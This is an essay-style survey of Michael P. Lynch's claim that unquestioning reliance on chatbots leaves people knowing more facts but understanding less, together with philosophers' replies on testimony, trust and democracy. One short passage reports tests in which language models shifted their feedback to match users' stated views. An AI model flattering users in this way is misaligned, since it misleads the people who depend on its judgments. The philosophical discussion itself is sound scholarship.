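# Michael P. Lynch's argument that generative AI threatens human epistemic agency

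## Knowledge, understanding and epistemic agency in Lynch's earlier work

Michael Patrick Lynch, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, argues that people who let chatbots work things out for them come to know more facts but understand less. He sees this as a threat to epistemic agency, roughly a person's capacity to form their own beliefs and take responsibility for them. He developed most of the reasoning between 2014 and 2021, before these chatbots appeared, in a book and several papers about search engines, smartphones and an imaginary brain implant.

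According to his curriculum vitae, Lynch received his doctorate from Syracuse University in 1995, has taught at the University of Connecticut since 2004 and directed its Humanities Institute from 2014 to 2023. Much of his academic work defends pluralism about truth, the view that what makes a statement true can differ between subjects, for example between physics and ethics. His books for general readers are mostly about truth and democracy, including *Know-it-All Society* (2019), which won the George Orwell Award. On his website, Lynch writes that he is "currently worrying about how AI is undermining human understanding" while he works on a book about the philosopher John Dewey.

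A chatbot is a program that answers in conversation. It runs on a large language model, a system that engineers train on huge amounts of text to produce text. In the basic training that Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues describe in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, the model repeatedly predicts the next word in a run of words and adjusts its internal weightings according to how far off it was. For Lynch's purposes, the important difference between chatbots and search engines is in how people use them. The search engines he wrote about in 2016 mainly returned a list of pages for the user to open and compare, whereas a chatbot gives one composed answer and takes follow-up questions.

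Two more terms come from epistemology, the branch of philosophy that deals with knowledge. Testimony is what someone else says, taken as a reason to believe it, and includes a stranger's directions as well as a witness's statement in court. Deference is believing something because a source says so, without weighing the reasons oneself. Testimony doesn't have to lead to deference; jurors, for example, are supposed to weigh what a witness tells them. It is open to dispute whether a chatbot's output is testimony, since no person vouches for it. Coeckelbergh (2025), in *AI and Epistemic Agency*, reports Freiman's proposal to classify beliefs that people get from conversational AI as "technology-based belief", separate from both testimony and what people learn by reading an instrument.

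### Three ways of knowing

In his 2016 book *The Internet of Us*, Lynch hypothesizes that information technology expands our ability to know in one way while impeding other, more complex ways (quoted in Goodreads' *The Internet of Us Quotes*). The complex ways require people to take responsibility for their own beliefs and to work creatively to grasp how information fits together. Lynch calls the first, easier way "Google-knowing", meaning knowledge from search engines and, more broadly, our growing dependence on digital means of knowing.

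Lynch sets out the distinction most carefully in *Understanding and Coming to Understand* (2017), a paper published a year after the book. He supposes that someone asks you the way to Larissa, a Greek city that Plato used in a similar example, and that you give the right answer. You might have looked it up on your phone. You might remember how you got there last year. Or you might also be able to explain why certain routes that look good on the map are impossible because of the terrain and the state of the roads. In the first case your answer rests on a reliable source, in the second on experience or reasons you possess, and in the third on a grasp of what depends on what. Lynch is willing to call all three knowledge. He calls the first knowing "in the receptive way", and the third is understanding.

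An example that is not Lynch's shows the differences. Someone with a prescription for tetracycline, an antibiotic, searches online for whether they can take it with milk and reads in the top result that they can't. The source is reliable and the answer is true, so they now have receptive knowledge. But if a friend tells them that milk is harmless, they can only reply that they read otherwise online. If they then learn from the leaflet that people who take the drug with milk end up with less of it in their blood, they have a reason to give the friend, and they believe responsibly. They may still not know why milk has this effect. Calcium in the milk binds to the drug in the gut, so the body absorbs less of it. Someone who understands this can work out, without looking anything up, that calcium tablets and calcium-based antacids would also be a problem, while milk at a quite different time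 of day probably wouldn't be.

Lynch worries about falsehoods on the internet, but his complaint applies to good information too. In an interview with Deutsche Welle (Abbany, 2016, *How the 'internet of us' is failing us*), he said that our devices give us "discrete packets" of fact that are incredibly useful piecemeal but leave out the hows and the whys. A historian knows more than what happened on which date. Lynch took the same view of big data, the large-scale analysis of records for patterns, because people can use correlations to make accurate predictions without knowing why the predictions are accurate. He wrote in the book that the pattern of what people like on Facebook reveals something about them, but not why they like it.

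The danger, Lynch wrote there, is that Google-knowing will "swamp other ways of knowing". He also wrote that the internet has already promoted "a more passive, more deferential way of knowing". This is a claim about what people do, and the three-way distinction can't establish it. Someone could accept everything Lynch says about Larissa and still think search engines leave people with more time and material for understanding.

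### Neuromedia

Lynch's best-known thought experiment takes the dependence to an extreme. In *Neuromedia, extended knowledge and understanding*, Lynch (2014) asked readers to imagine "the functions of your smartphone miniaturized to a cellular level" and connected to their neural network. He called this neuromedia. A person with neuromedia could look something up just by thinking about it, and the contents of Wikipedia would come to mind much as a memory does.

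The neuromedia case bears on an existing debate about whether the mind can be extended, meaning that a well-integrated tool can count as part of its user's thinking. Some philosophers think it can, and on their view a notebook or a phone may hold some of what its owner knows. Lynch pointed out that with neuromedia the extension also goes the other way, because the device is "extending in". This makes it hard to say where the person's knowledge stops and the instrument's information begins. Lynch therefore asks whether people have to do their own knowing, or whether instruments can do some or all of it for them.

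In *The Internet of Us*, he added a disaster in which everybody's implant crashes after generations of people have come to depend on such implants. *In the Digital Age, We Know More but Understand Less* (Olney, 2016) summarised this scenario for a radio audience as the book's starting point.

They would lose whatever they knew only by receiving it. Someone who had worked out why milk interferes with tetracycline would still understand it and could reason from it, while someone who had only called up the answer would have nothing and might have had little practice at finding answers in other ways. Lynch thinks we are partway there already. He wrote that people have access to more information than ever, "whether or not we have neuromedia", but in other respects know less.

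The crash by itself is evidence only that dependence is risky. People who go blind lose a great deal of knowledge about their surroundings, but nobody infers that sight was a poor way to know things. Lynch has to show that the neuromedia generation was missing something even while the implants still worked. To do so, he needs an account of understanding that rules out acquiring it by download.

When Abbany remarked that the neuromedia implant sounded kind of nice, Lynch agreed that it would be, "in many, many ways". It would make life more convenient, and people who could think to one another might find new kinds of art or ways of practising medicine, though they would also find it easier to fight wars. Asked about his statement that he is not anti-technology, he said "Absolutely not", and explained that the trouble lies in relying exclusively on digital means, which can blind people to the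 value of other ways of gaining knowledge.

Turner (2022), in *Neuromedia, Cognitive Offloading, and Intellectual Perseverance*, takes Lynch's neuromedia implant more literally, as a near-future brain-computer interface, and asks how it would affect a person's character. Cognitive offloading means handing a mental task to a tool. Turner expects neuromedia to damage perseverance, the disposition to keep going mentally when an intellectual goal gets hard. This harm differs from the one Lynch describes, because a person could lose the habit of persisting and still understand a good deal, at least for a while.

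### Understanding as something a person has to achieve

Lynch argues in the 2017 paper that understanding can't be downloaded. He begins with the state of understanding, in which a person grasps dependency relations (what depends on what) and not just correlations. Suppose, as in his example from Plato's *Euthyphro*, that things are holy if and only if the gods love them. Someone could know this without knowing whether things are holy because the gods love them or the gods love them because they are holy. Until they know which, they don't understand holiness. Dependency relations needn't be causal. In chess, moving a bishop to a certain square changes its position (a causal relation), exposes it to a pawn (a logical one), and is allowed because of how the rules define a bishop.

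A person who understands something can usually explain it, tell which explanations won't work, and know which question to ask next. They can also say what would follow if things were different, as a doctor does when deciding whether to give a drug. Understanding comes in degrees. It is often tacit, so people can forget that they understand something.

This raises a puzzle about "grasping", the word philosophers usually reach for here. Grasping sounds like an act, while understanding is a standing condition that a person keeps when asleep. Lynch's solution is to separate the two. Grasping belongs to the act of coming to understand, and the state of understanding is a belief which that act leaves behind. On his final definition, a belief amounts to understanding of a subject when:

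1. grasping the dependency relations in the subject caused the person to hold it;
2. the belief is about those relations;
3. holding it helps the person to give justified explanations of the subject;
4. it disposes the person to draw further justified inferences, both about what is the case and about what would be the case if things were otherwise.

The first condition carries the weight in everything Lynch later says about technology, because it makes a belief's history part of what understanding is.

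He then argues that the act is creative. It produces an idea that is new to the person, is valuable to their thinking, comes from putting things together in imagination, and arrives with some surprise, a feeling that they couldn't have had it a moment earlier. The idea doesn't have to be new to anyone else, a point Lynch borrows from the philosopher Margaret Boden. She asks whether a twelve-year-old who had never read *Macbeth* and compared sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve would be any less creative because Shakespeare got there first. A child who sees for the first time why 0.150 is smaller than 0.5 has had the same kind of insight.

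Lynch argues that following somebody else's proof can be creative, as inventing one is. He thinks that denying this confuses originality, which is rare, with creativity for the person concerned. He also allows that some steps are too trivial to count, because someone who understands a claim well enough will see what follows from it without a new act of understanding each time.

Lynch's account applies to the internet through testimony. If you tell me that whales are mammals, and you are reliable and it's true, I know it without effort. If you add that leading scientists believe it, I now believe it responsibly. I don't understand why whales are mammals in either case. You can give me the explanation, but I still have to grasp it. Similarly, an art teacher can show a pupil how to paint and suggest what to paint, but the pupil creates something only by moving beyond imitation. Lynch concludes,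 "Understanding can't be outsourced." The same fact explains why we prize understanding, since it is an achievement, and we value creativity for its own sake as well as for its uses.

The slogan is stronger than the argument behind it. Lynch says that another person can supply the basis for understanding, including all the knowledge it requires, but not the last step, the act of grasping. It follows, though Lynch does not say so in the paper, that a search result or a chatbot's explanation could be as good a starting point as a textbook for a reader who works to grasp it. And because Lynch's definition of understanding includes the act of grasping, the conclusion that a passive recipient doesn't understand is partly true by definition. A critic might imagine an implant that installed the belief about calcium together with every ability to explain it and reason from it. Lynch would have to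 say that the person with the implant didn't understand, which some readers will find hard to accept.

### Epistemic agency

After their 2018 handbook chapter "Googling", Lynch and the philosopher Hanna Gunn wrote *The Internet and Epistemic Agency* (Gunn and Lynch 2021), which examines how online life affects people as believers. It defines epistemic agency as "our capacity to take responsibility for our own epistemically relevant mental states", and for our wider contributions to our epistemic environment. These mental states are chiefly beliefs, and the environment is the stock of information and opinion that other people draw on. A person who shares a false story without checking it has therefore failed as an epistemic agent, even if they never believed it.

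Gunn and Lynch note that in the internet's early days, the general view was that it widens this capacity. Knowledge became easier to reach and more widely spread, and more people took part in producing it. Someone with a rare illness can read research once kept in medical libraries, question a doctor's advice with reasons, and post an account of their own symptoms for others. Objections later arose over fake news, enormous quantities of misinformation, and readers who seemed ready to believe whatever they saw on social media. Gunn and Lynch examine these objections and conclude that some uses of the internet can undermine both our agency and our ability to exercise it responsibly, "even as those same uses increase agency in other ways". For example, a patient who benefits from an online forum may also pick up a false cure there and pass it on.

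Lynch had described a less visible way of losing control in the 2016 interview. He acknowledged to Abbany that libraries filter too, since they can't buy every book. But searching the internet, he said, is like walking past a shelf where the books keep changing to suit your interests and those of millions of other people, and the changes in turn alter what interests you. A reader who pays no attention to this process has less say in their own beliefs than they think.

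Responsibility of this kind seems to require some control, and it isn't obvious that people control their beliefs. Nobody can simply decide to believe that it is raining, for example. Coeckelbergh, who defines epistemic agency as the control people may exercise over their beliefs and cites Gunn and Lynch on responsibility, doubts that we can be responsible for beliefs formed under influences beyond our control. But he doesn't think we need a theory of free belief before we can address the problem. People can step back and reflect on their beliefs, at least to some extent, and most want to. A technology that makes such reflection harder diminishes their agency, even if they remain free in principle to believe what they like.

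Agency in this sense differs from understanding, and the argument about chatbots needs both. A patient who doesn't know enough chemistry to understand why a pharmacist's advice about tetracycline is true can still take responsibility for believing it, by choosing the pharmacist carefully and asking whether the advice is settled. So to conclude that people become worse epistemic agents when they understand less, one must assume that people who stop working things out for themselves also stop checking whom or what they rely on.

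## Lynch's case against unquestioning reliance on chatbots

Lynch applied these ideas to chatbots in his talk "AI, Rights, and Epistemic Agency" at the University of Connecticut on 9 October 2025. Murray (2025) quoted the central passage in *AI Across the Atlantic*. Lynch granted that AI lets people learn about the world more quickly than ever. But he warned that as we question it less and leave more of our thinking to it, we become "less reflective and creative". He added, "We know more facts; but we understand less", a variation on the subtitle of *The Internet of Us*.

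### What Lynch has said since 2022

The talk was part of a symposium at the University of Connecticut Humanities Institute. The programme, in *A humanistic look at AI*, lists a last panel on "Rights (to Life, Liberty and the Pursuit of Happiness?)" and how AI will transform property, labour and human rights. Another speaker on the panel, Avijit Ghosh of the AI company Hugging Face, discussed using AI to allocate goods, such as matching people to jobs. Lynch was concerned with what people may do to themselves by using AI, whereas Ghosh's cases involve somebody else using it on them.

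On 5 May 2026 the University of Connecticut Humanities Institute released a 20-minute recording of the talk as "The Oracle of Chatbot", an episode of its podcast. According to the written summary in the institute's *What Are We Talking About When We Talk About AI?* (2025), Lynch starts from the human capacity to make life plans, engage in projects and make decisions, which he treats as the foundation of human rights. He considers the most pressing question about the spread of AI to be how chatbots will affect epistemic agency as they become part of social life. Chatbots can be a tool that extends this agency, and the difficulty begins when they "move out of the realm of tool". The summary's wording is the institute's and may not be Lynch's.

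Lynch has said little else about generative AI. His 2024 curriculum vitae lists a talk called "Truth, AI and the Epistemic Condition", which he gave as a keynote in Valencia and Copenhagen in 2023 and at Florida Atlantic University in 2024. None of the 77 articles and chapters on the list has AI in its title, and nor do any of his newspaper and magazine essays. The University of Connecticut's *Michael Lynch* describes two essays he wrote for *Psychology Today* in early 2025, one about why everything seems political and one criticising Meta for ending its fact-checking programme.

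Lynch also took part in "Care", a podcast episode that the University of Connecticut Humanities Institute released on 19 May 2026. He, the literary scholar Anna Mae Duane and the epidemiologist Ihsane Hmamouchi discuss, among other things, whether a chatbot can care about a person. According to the institute, over 30% of AI users turn to chatbots for therapy or companionship. People who confide in a chatbot probably question it less than people who use it to look things up, but the institute's description of the episode does not mention any view of Lynch's on this.

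### The argument step by step

The quotation and the institute's summary together give most of an argument. In the version below, "quoted" marks what Lynch said in the passage Murray reported, "summary" marks what the institute attributes to him, and "supplied" marks a step that his argument needs but that neither source attributes to the talk.

1. Human rights rest on people's capacity to make life plans, carry out projects and make decisions. (Summary)
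2. People can't exercise this capacity properly without epistemic agency. (Supplied)
3. A tool can extend epistemic agency. (Summary)
4. A chatbot stops being such a tool (summary) when people trust it without question and rely on it to figure things out for them (supplied).
5. The more people trust and rely on AI in this way, the less reflective and creative they become. (Quoted)
6. Understanding takes reflective and creative work by the person who is to have it. (Supplied, from Lynch's 2017 paper)
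7. So these people know more facts but understand less. (Quoted)
8. People who reflect less and understand less have less epistemic agency. (Supplied)
9. So unquestioning reliance on chatbots weakens the capacity on which human rights rest. (Supplied)

The list omits responsibility for belief and trust in testimony because neither source shows Lynch discussing them in the talk. They come from the earlier work, whose definition of epistemic agency much better suits the argument that people who understand less have less of it. The institute's summary defines epistemic agency as our capacity to know about the world. On that definition, a chatbot that supplies more facts would seem to increase it, and Lynch would have to show that the lost understanding outweighs the gain. In 2021, Lynch and Gunn had defined it as the capacity to take responsibility for one's own beliefs. Unquestioning trust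 reduces that capacity almost by definition, since the person has stopped asking whether they ought to believe what they read.

Nothing in Lynch's work suggests that people lose their human rights if they let the capacity those rights rest on wither, though the premise about rights could also be misread that way. In a 2021 chapter, *Truth as a Democratic Value*, Lynch borrowed the philosopher Stephen Darwall's distinction between appraisal respect, which people earn by accomplishing something difficult, and basic respect, which we owe them just for being persons. Lynch applied this distinction to people as believers, arguing that we owe it to every citizen to treat them as someone who could give and ask for reasons, however little they know.

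Someone who consults a chatbot about everything therefore loses some of their ability to use their rights, even though they still have them. Suppose they are free to choose any career. Asking the chatbot what nurses earn and how long the training takes makes them better able to choose. If they ask which career to take up and simply accept the answer "nursing", they have still formally exercised their freedom, but they can't say why nursing suits them and may not notice when the reasons for it no longer hold.

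A more serious difficulty is that Lynch conflates trusting a chatbot without question with failing to understand what it tells you. Often, only one of these happens. The person from the earlier example, who wants to know whether they can drink milk with tetracycline, might distrust the chatbot's answer and confirm it against the leaflet in the box, yet still have no idea why milk matters. Somebody else might never doubt the chatbot but keep asking why until they understand that calcium binds to the drug. Checking answers is the obvious cure for unquestioning trust, but it would not by itself restore understanding, and some people could understand a great deal without checking.

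Lynch's claim that we become less reflective and creative also goes further than anything in the 2017 paper. There he argued that a person who skips the act of grasping something doesn't understand it. That person could still understand the next thing perfectly well. In the talk, he said that people themselves change as their trust and reliance grow. This is a prediction about behaviour, and his definition of understanding can't support it.

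### If chatbots were always right

Lynch's argument in the passage Murray quoted does not depend on chatbots making errors. He grants that AI users *know* more facts, so he counts what they take in as knowledge, presumably of the receptive kind. His complaint would therefore still apply if chatbots improved until they were never wrong, because users would still have to grasp things for themselves to understand them. On this point Lynch should worry more about accurate chatbots than inaccurate ones, since people often start thinking about an answer when they find a mistake in it.

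Lynch's argument about responsibility is weaker. If a chatbot had been right for twenty years and its users knew that, believing it would be responsible, just as it is usually responsible to believe a pharmacist. Lynch could answer that users who never question a chatbot don't know its record. But they could easily look it up, and he would then have to base his case on the value of understanding.

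Nobody can understand everything, though, and Lynch doesn't object to people crossing bridges without knowing any engineering. In the 2021 chapter he treats widespread mistrust of experts as a danger and complains that the internet encourages a "do-it-yourself approach to inquiry", so he can't hold that people should work everything out for themselves. He needs to say which subjects they should work out. The talk's starting point suggests that these are the subjects that bear on their own plans and decisions, which for a citizen include politics.

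### Truth as a democratic value

In the 2021 chapter, Lynch asks whether democracies have a special interest in their citizens believing what is true. He rejects the obvious answer that true belief is a good like income, which citizens need and the state should protect and distribute fairly. Governments can't hand out beliefs, and a person who spent all day adding one to numbers would have more true beliefs than most people without being better off in any way that matters. People in a free society also disagree about whose beliefs are true.

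Lynch proposes starting from the pursuit of truth, and argues that true belief gets its political value from the value of pursuing it. Citizens need some way of finding things out to legislate rationally or take part in politics meaningfully. A state that unfairly denies people education, or the concepts they need to understand public problems, also fails to treat them as potential participants in the exchange of reasons. For this second reason, access to the means of inquiry would matter even if it never improved policy. He compares inquiry to climbing a mountain, where reaching the top may be valuable but "there is also worth in the climb itself".

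Lynch wrote the chapter before the current chatbots existed, and he doesn't discuss AI in it. But he says that a just democracy must give citizens "the means to figure out what to believe", and four years later he warned against relying on AI to figure things out for us. If pursuing truth has a value of its own, a chatbot that told citizens what to think about taxes would take something from them even if it was always right.

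Two of Lynch's concerns in the chapter could also be used to defend chatbots. He wants fair access to the means of inquiry, which a chatbot seems to provide when it explains a ballot measure to someone who left school at sixteen, at any hour and in their own language. He also fears that citizens are losing a "common currency of reasons" because each side distrusts the other's experts. If most people consulted the same few chatbots, they might at least begin from the same facts.

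Lynch could reply by appealing to his account of what democracies should protect, which he calls reliable social-epistemic practices. His examples come from science, journalism, education and law. These practices aim at true belief, achieve it more often than not, and involve public interactions between agents. A private conversation with a chatbot might meet the first two conditions, but it doesn't obviously meet the third. Reporters, by contrast, publish their stories where other people can correct them. "The chatbot told me" is also a poor reason to offer someone who doesn't already trust the chatbot. A user who asked for the underlying reasons and sources could offer those instead, but an unquestioning user hasn't asked for them.

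Lynch took the subject further in *On Truth in Politics* (2025), which Shaliakhina reviewed for the *Review of Democracy* in *Michael Patrick Lynch Warns*. He imagines a people called the Twitbookians, who say only what their allies will approve of and their enemies will condemn, while sincerely believing that they follow the evidence. The more our politics resembles theirs, he argues, the less democratic it becomes. He also holds that political judgements can be true. On his account, a true one belongs to a vision of social life that is consistent and fits the facts outside politics, such as those about climate and disease. Lynch therefore can't object to deferring to chatbots on politics by saying that there are no political truths for them to get right. His objection has to rest on the value of working things out for oneself.

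As a remedy, Lynch proposes massive investment in what he calls epistemic infrastructure, which includes affordable education, independent journalism and the responsible use of AI. Shaliakhina finds the diagnosis convincing but thinks the practical solutions, among them media literacy for AI, "remain mere aspirations". Lynch never fully addresses what to do while people in power deliberately dismantle the institutions he relies on. The criticism also applies to the 2025 talk, in which Lynch described a harm that grows with people's trust and reliance. Without some account of responsible use, readers can't tell when their own trust has become too great.

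### Chatbots in public debate and at elections

Lazar and Manuali (2025), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, are more hopeful about language models, though they share some of Lynch's concerns. They reviewed projects in which researchers used models to summarise what citizens say, find statements that many people can support, represent individuals, and run discussions. In one project, participants wrote their own statements and gave their opinions, and a model then proposed new statements. Afterwards, 84% of participants said the statement assigned to them captured their view of abortion policy excellently or exceptionally. Other researchers trained models on survey data from the 2022 Brazilian election to predict a person's political preferences, so that a model might one day stand in for that person in a collective decision.

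Lazar and Manuali conclude that societies should keep language models well away from formal democratic decisions. They oppose automating the parts of democracy that are valuable in themselves and not just for their results. Lynch's example of the mountain climber supports the same view. If a model stood in for a voter and predicted their vote perfectly, the voter would still not have done the work of making up their mind.

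But Lazar and Manuali also think that language models can strengthen the informal public sphere, where people look for information, form groups around shared concerns and hold their leaders to account. Lynch's worry applies here, since most people who ask a chatbot about politics are looking for information. The two positions are still compatible, because Lazar and Manuali are discussing what the models could do, and Lynch is discussing what happens when people stop questioning them. How much people think for themselves depends largely on how the chatbot is designed. In one of the projects, the chatbot asked participants which values they thought were at stake in an issue, then asked follow-up questions. Answering such questions takes at least some thought, which a person may skip by asking the chatbot for a verdict.

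Elections can help test which complaints about chatbots depend on their answers being wrong. Just before the November 2026 midterms, McQue (2026) reported for the US broadcaster NPR, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates. In a Pew survey earlier that year, about half of American adults said they used chatbots, and about 42% of those users said they searched for information with them.

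Someone who asks about a voter registration deadline needs only receptive knowledge, because knowing why the deadline falls on a particular day wouldn't help them vote. If the answer is wrong and they trust it without question, they may lose their chance to vote, so they have good reason to check with the election office. But this is an ordinary complaint about accuracy, and a more accurate chatbot would remove it.

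Recommendations of candidates are closer to what Lynch has in mind. A voter who accepts a chatbot's recommendation but ignores the reasons can't defend the choice to a neighbour or tell which news about the candidate should change their mind. A more accurate chatbot wouldn't solve either problem. But voters have long followed party lists, newspaper endorsements and well-informed friends, and few people think this deprives them of epistemic agency. Lynch would have to explain how a chatbot is different. His best answer is probably publicity, which his 2021 chapter already treats as part of good inquiry. A rival campaign can read a newspaper's endorsement and answer it, but nobody who disagrees sees what a chatbot recommends in a private conversation.

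## Philosophers on whether relying on a chatbot weakens the thinker

Hardly any philosophers have responded to Lynch's claims about chatbots, partly because he has said so little about them and partly because most of the relevant papers came out before his 2025 talk. Coeckelbergh explicitly builds on Lynch's earlier work, including *The Internet of Us* and the paper with Gunn. Schneider (2024), in *Chatbot Epistemology*, thanks Lynch for discussion and lists three of his works but doesn't engage with them, and Heersmink and colleagues mention him only in a footnote about search engines. Other philosophers don't respond to Lynch, but they disagree among themselves about claims his argument depends on.

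### How chatbots might weaken agency

Coeckelbergh asks how AI affects people who want to change their minds. He borrows the example of Claire, who grew up among racists, believes that white people like her are superior, and then learns that no scientific evidence supports this. AI could make it harder for her to drop the belief in three ways. A political manipulator might use it to target her with racist propaganda. Search engines and social media might leave her in a bubble where she never sees other views. Or AI might keep showing her statistics, such as a correlation between skin colour and success in her society, which she could mistake for evidence of superiority. Claire remains free to change her mind in all three cases, but doing so takes effort, while keeping the belief takes little or none. Coeckelbergh compares this to a supermarket that puts certain products where shoppers will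 notice them.

Lynch's argument about chatbots is mostly about how people acquire beliefs, and Coeckelbergh adds a worry about whether they will revise them. Someone who took a belief from a chatbot without question could still be a decent epistemic agent if they dropped it on learning that it was wrong, but Coeckelbergh fears that people will stop doing that too. He sums up Lynch's view of search engines as "Googling is believing" and adds that "using AI is believing". He doesn't expect people to question everything, though, and remarks that a moment when you feel very much in love is not a good time to examine whether you love your partner.

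His examples come mainly from social media. The point about statistics hardly applies to chatbots, since Claire could ask one why the correlation doesn't show superiority, but the point about the bubble applies better. Schneider cites tests in which Anthropic researchers asked five language models, all from 2023 or earlier, for feedback on arguments, poems and mathematics. The feedback tended to change with the user's stated preferences, so Claire may end up in a bubble if she tells a chatbot what she believes.

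Schneider worries mainly about how such problems add up. She compares chatbot users to the proverbial frog that doesn't notice the water slowly coming to the boil. Chatbots make things up, and users can't see how they arrive at an answer. Yet people confide in chatbots and come to treat them as friends, so they trust the answers more. Some of the companies that make chatbots also run social media platforms, and already know how to hold people's attention by playing on their emotions. No single step seems alarming, so people may lose much of their agency without deciding to give it up.

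Lynch's argument leaves out friendship and commercial manipulation, which help explain why people might stop questioning a chatbot. But Schneider's case depends much more than his on chatbots being bad sources. If companies made their chatbots accurate, private and honest, most of her objections would disappear. One remaining objection, which she reports from other writers, is that people who leave creative and analytical work to AI may use those abilities less. This is Lynch's main worry, and Schneider gives no measurements relevant to it.

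### Whether understanding can be passed on

Lynch holds that people can give one another knowledge but not understanding. In *Understanding and Testimony*, Hazlett calls this "testimonial understanding pessimism" and describes it as the standard view in epistemology. A common argument for it, which resembles Lynch's, is that understanding is an intellectual achievement and nothing we get from testimony is an achievement, so we can't get understanding from testimony.

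Critics attack both premises. One objection is that understanding isn't always an achievement. If you come home to find your pillow in tatters and your dog nibbling on a scrap of it, you understand at once why the pillow is ruined, but you haven't achieved anything. Lynch could reply that this step is too trivial to count as an act of coming to understand, since he allows that some steps are.

The objection to the other premise is harder for him to answer. Learning a plain fact from somebody can also take a lot of work, because the listener has to grasp the concepts, figure out what the speaker means, and judge whether the speaker is reliable and sincere. And nobody can believe something for you, any more than they can understand it for you. Hazlett thinks pessimists must identify some kind of work that understanding always takes and knowledge from testimony never does. He doubts they can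 do so without requiring too much work for understanding or too little for knowledge.

Lynch's best candidate for something a speaker can't pass on to a listener is a grasp of what depends on what. Someone can learn that faulty wiring caused a house fire without knowing how faulty wiring could cause one. Philosophers who think testimony can pass on understanding will reply that a speaker can explain this too, by saying that a loose connection gets hot and ignites whatever is nearby. Lynch would say that the listener still has to see how the pieces fit together. At this point the two sides agree about what happens between speaker and listener, but disagree about whether to call it passing on understanding.

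Many philosophers doubt that chatbots understand anything. In *Counter-Closure Principles in the Age of Complex Software Systems*, Baggio examines the principle that if you come to understand something solely through what a source tells you, the source must understand it too. This would rule out chatbots as teachers if they understand nothing. The principle rests on the idea that testimony only passes on what the source already has.

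Baggio first attacks a similar principle about reasoning. Someone looks at an expensive watch, reads 2:58 and concludes that they aren't late for a meeting at seven. It is really 2:57, so they have reasoned from a falsehood, but they still know that they aren't late. For testimony, he discusses Lilith, a science teacher who denies climate change but reads the right sources and explains to her class how greenhouse gases warm the planet. Knowledge requires belief, so her students seem to learn something that she doesn't know. Malfatti (2019) notes that if students do learn in such cases, testimony can create knowledge as well as transmit it. Baggio argues that sources can produce such benefits in other people without having the corresponding mental states themselves.

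Lilith is an imperfect analogy for a chatbot, because she understands the explanation but refuses to accept it. But Lynch could accept Baggio's whole thesis. On Lynch's account, the obstacle lies in the person who receives the explanation, whatever the source understands. Baggio agrees with him about this. He rejects the theory that understanding is just knowledge of an explanation, partly because it would imply that a reliable program could make its users understand by giving them explanations they believed but could barely follow.

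Suppose, as a test case, that an AI system proves a conjecture that mathematicians have failed to settle for years. A proof checker, a program that verifies every step of a formal proof, certifies the result. Human experts then work through the proof until they understand it.

The certificate is an excellent reason to believe the theorem, but it doesn't help anyone see why the theorem is true. The experts have to work to see that, as Lynch would expect, and he thinks that following someone else's proof can be a creative act. But his account doesn't imply that they must fail because a machine found the proof. These experts learned to read proofs by doing mathematics themselves, so the example doesn't show how well someone could follow such a proof if AI had done their mathematics for them since school.

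### Judging a chatbot's answers

In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus asks whether we should believe what a chatbot tells us without checking it elsewhere. When a student tells him they are from Vermont, he believes it because he assumes they know where they are from and are being sincere. He argues that chatbots don't have beliefs in the usual sense, so they can't be knowledgeable or sincere. People can also trust an object by adopting what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls an unquestioning attitude towards it. Magnus thinks we shouldn't take this attitude towards chatbots. Lynch warns against this same attitude, although Magnus doesn't cite him.

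He then goes through five ways people usually decide whether to believe something they read online, and argues that chatbots frustrate all of them.

- **Authority.** We believe established sources over disreputable ones. A chatbot can't be an authority, according to Magnus, because it has a model of how people write and no model of the world they write about.
- **Style.** People who write like physicists usually know some physics. A chatbot can write like a physicist whether or not the content is right.
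- **Plausibility.** Readers can still reject absurd answers. But a claim that merely sounds plausible deserves belief only if somebody sincerely asserts it, and chatbots don't distinguish their guesses from their assertions.
- **Calibration.** We test a source on what we already know and then trust it on the rest. ChatGPT gave Magnus fairly good answers about a much-discussed argument in the philosophy of science, and then terrible ones about an obscure thesis related to it.
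- **Sampling.** We compare several sources. Asking several chatbots adds little, and someone who is going to consult traditional sources anyway hardly needs the chatbot.

Magnus's examples come from the ChatGPT of 2023, and his point about authority is much less convincing now. Later systems have solved new problems from mathematics competitions, which is hard to explain if they have learned only patterns of writing. His points about style and calibration remain more convincing. Newer chatbots make fewer mistakes, but their wrong answers are as well written as their right ones, and a user who has checked ten answers about history has learned little about whether the next answer, about tax, is correct.

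Heersmink and colleagues are less pessimistic. They say users should match their trust in a chatbot to how trustworthy it is, and point out that we have a similar problem with human experts. Most people can't assess a climate model, but they can ask whether a scientist's claims fit the consensus, what other experts think of the scientist, how often the scientist has been right, and who is paying. These questions are harder to answer about a chatbot. Companies don't disclose exactly what text they trained it on, so users can't tell which subjects it covers well. Even specialists usually can't explain why it gave a particular answer, so nobody can fully vouch for it.

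They add that a chatbot's answers look like testimony but aren't. Some philosophers think we may believe any intelligible speaker unless we have a reason not to, while others think we always need some positive reason. Chatbots can mislead people on either view, because their answers are intelligible and have the confidence and fluency that we treat as reasons to believe a human speaker. Heersmink and colleagues want developers to make chatbots seem less like people, show their sources and indicate how confident they are in an answer. They admit that these changes would make the conversation flow less smoothly. In the meantime, users can check answers against other sources and what they already know.

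This gives Lynch the standard he lacks for judging how much trust is too much, although it would allow almost complete trust in a chatbot with a good enough record.

Some philosophers dispute that chatbots fall short of testimony. In the Conference on Philosophy of AI's *Book of Abstracts* (2025), Fabio Tollon and Guido Löhr argue that a chatbot can make assertions because it can be answerable for its claims, even though we can't hold it accountable for them. In the same volume, Jakob Ohlhorst argues that apparent trust in a chatbot is disguised self-trust. His evidence is a series of reports about users who developed delusions in conversation with one. If he is right, these users haven't deferred to anybody, and Lynch's complaint that people hand over their thinking misdescribes what went wrong. But Ohlhorst's account seems far-fetched for someone who asks whether they can drink milk with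 tetracycline and has no opinion for the chatbot to reflect.

Hila (2025), in *The epistemological consequences of llms*, worries about everybody relying on chatbots. In Hila's view, chatbots pass on knowledge that people have already justified by reflection, but can't reflect themselves. If people then use chatbots as their justification, fewer of them will have reasons of their own, and the continued supply of knowledge depends on people who do. A theorem first proved by an AI would challenge part of this view, because nobody would have justified it beforehand.

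### Deferring to a source as good as the experts

Forecasting gives the best case for simply believing what AI tells us. The platform Metaculus has bots and professional forecasters answer the same questions, and scores both once the outcomes are known. The professionals led in the earlier tournaments. The case for believing the bots is strongest where such scores show them doing as well as the professionals.

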